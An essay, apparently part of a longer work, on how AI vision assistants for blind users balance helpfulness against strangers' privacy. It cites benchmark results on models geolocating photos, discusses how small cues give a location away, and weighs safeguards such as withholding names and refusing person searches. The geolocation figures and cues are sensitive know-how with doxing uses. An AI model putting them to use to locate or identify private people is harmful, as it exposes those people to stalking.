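In 2023, it was still notable for a general-purpose model to name the right city from a photo. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) introduced a test called DoxBench, on which OpenAI's o3 found the right metropolitan area 99% of the time. Its median error was 5.46 km, according to *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026). With web search and the ability to zoom in, the error fell to 1.09 km for a set of people photographed at private homes.

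DoxBench's pictures came from California, which made the task easier. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world and excluded famous landmarks and anything that stated the location directly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash located 25.7% of them to within 1 km and 58.5% to within 25 km, for about 17 cents each. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also left out pictures dominated by landmarks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro named the correct city for 51.3% of the rest.

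Results depend heavily on the kind of picture. In *Where or Who?* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in October and November 2026. The table shows how many photographs each model placed within a given distance of where they were taken.

| Model | Flickr photos, 1 km | Flickr photos, 25 km | Street-view images, 1 km | Street-view images, 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% | 41.0% | 7.0% | 15.7% |
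| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17.2% | 29.0% | 6.1% | 11.7% |

People often photograph something recognisable for Flickr, a photo-sharing site, whereas a street-view camera records whatever it passes. Even the 7% overstates the model's ability, because 274 of the 5,000 street-view images (5.5%) had their coordinates printed on them. A snapshot of a platform is probably harder to locate than a typical Flickr photo and easier than a typical street-view image, but a legible station sign would identify the station.

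In September 2026 Anthropic said its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The investigative outlet Bellingcat tested this claim. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) reports big improvements but concludes that humans remain key.

Location is dangerous mainly because it reduces the number of people who could match the other details. An estimate with an error of 1 km does not reveal an address. A circle of that radius covers about 3.1 square kilometres and, at 5,000 people per square kilometre, contains about 15,700 people. But if A lives inside it, the expected number of other people who share A's three traits falls from one to about 0.16.

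Small details often determine where a model places a photograph. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a small floor sign in Khmer script showed that a photograph was taken in Cambodia. When Shi and colleagues altered a few such details, the share of photographs that Gemini placed within 1 km of their true location fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. An assistant can't edit a picture that is already online, but it can leave out the name of a shop behind a stranger when nobody has asked about it.

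### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs a blind user |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a badge instead of reading it out | The stranger's name and employer | The user must ask the person who they are |
| Give coarser detail about strangers | The stranger's place in a larger crowd | It is harder to pick one person out |
| Refuse to search for a pictured person | Name, address and online history | The user can't find out who is on a stage |
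| Keep no memory of strangers between sessions | Routines and movements | The assistant can't warn that someone has reappeared |
| Apply stricter rules to children | School and daily route | A parent may get less help finding their own child |

Summarising a badge protects A only if the summary is vague enough. "A hospital lanyard" omits the name but reveals the employer, the detail that reduced 50 candidates to one. "A staff lanyard" still tells the traveller that A has some kind of job, and leaves out almost nothing relevant to a question about trains.

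Coarser descriptions work best when the assistant adjusts the level of detail to the request. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) has models choose how precisely to state where a photograph was taken, based on its context. The same approach works for describing people. "An adult to your left" is enough for a traveller who wants to ask someone for directions, and the assistant can mention a coat or a beard if two adults are standing there. But a determined user can keep asking for more, so the assistant has to consider what its answers reveal together.

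Refusing to search is the safeguard that inconveniences the traveller least, because nobody needs a stranger's history to ask about a train. It also blocks the most harmful step. The refusal has to cover searches based on a description as well as on a face. Otherwise, the assistant could look up a wheelchair user at a particular hospital without breaking the rule. An exception for people performing a public role, such as a speaker on a stage, would restore most of the information blind users lose.

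Keeping no memory of strangers is more reliable than instructing an assistant to be discreet about them, because an assistant can't reveal a record it never kept. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of what commercial assistants disclose from memory, ChatGPT gave a safe response 47.4% of the time and Claude 44.4%. Keeping no memory has a serious drawback for a blind person who suspects that somebody is following them, since a sighted person might notice the same stranger three days running. The blind person could save the pictures and ask a friend or a Be My Eyes volunteer to compare them, so the assistant wouldn't need to remember every stranger.

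The stricter rules for children should limit what the assistant volunteers but still let a parent search a scene for their child. A blind father at a playground can say his daughter is wearing a yellow coat and ask where she is. The assistant can point him towards a child in a yellow coat without reading out a crest or describing the other children. It should add that it can't confirm who the child is.

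### Reading a doctor's badge

A blind patient in a hospital bed hears someone come in, takes a picture and asks what the badge says. The assistant should read out the name and the job title. Hospitals issue badges so that patients know who is treating them, and blind patients need to know this as much as anyone else. It is also a matter of safety, because the patient may be about to accept an injection from this person.

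The system should treat the same badge differently on the platform, where A is another passenger. A has no dealings with the traveller, and the name would mainly be useful for looking A up. Withholding it denies the traveller information that a sighted passenger could have, but the loss is small because the traveller can ask A directly.

An assistant has to infer the setting from the picture and the user's words, and a user could lie about being a patient. To limit the harm from such a lie, the assistant should report only what is printed on the badge. It should not look the doctor up unless the patient asks about something connected with their care, such as the doctor's specialty. A householder who wants to check the badge of someone who says they are there to read the gas meter has an equally good claim to this help.

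### Describing an attacker to the police

Someone shoves a blind woman on the platform and takes her bag. Her phone was recording, and she asks the assistant to describe the person for the police. She needs a description that singles out the thief. A large k would harm strangers here, because a description that fits 50 people in the town gives the police 49 innocent people to suspect.

When describing an attacker caught on a recording, the assistant should give every visible detail that might distinguish them, including build, hair, skin tone, clothing, tattoos, any writing on the clothes and the direction in which they left. It should separate what the recording shows clearly from what is blurred. It should include skin tone but not guess at ethnicity, because a wrong guess could cast suspicion on a whole group. A description of little more than skin tone and a dark jacket carries the same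 risk, so the assistant should say when the recording shows too little to tell one person from another.

The assistant should still refuse to name the attacker or search for them. A mistaken name could bring the police, or the victim's angry relatives, to the home of someone who was never on the platform. The police can investigate for themselves, under rules that don't bind an assistant's users.

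Someone might make up a story about an assault to get a fuller description of a stranger. A sighted person would gain little from this, because they could already see everything in the picture. But a name or an address would be new to them, so the system must refuse to search for either, however convincing the story is.

The usual advice to delete pictures of strangers also needs an exception for the victim, who has a reason to keep the recording even though the company that runs the assistant does not. She should give the police the original, because the assistant may have described the wrong person in a crowded scene, and an officer who looks at the recording can correct the mistake.
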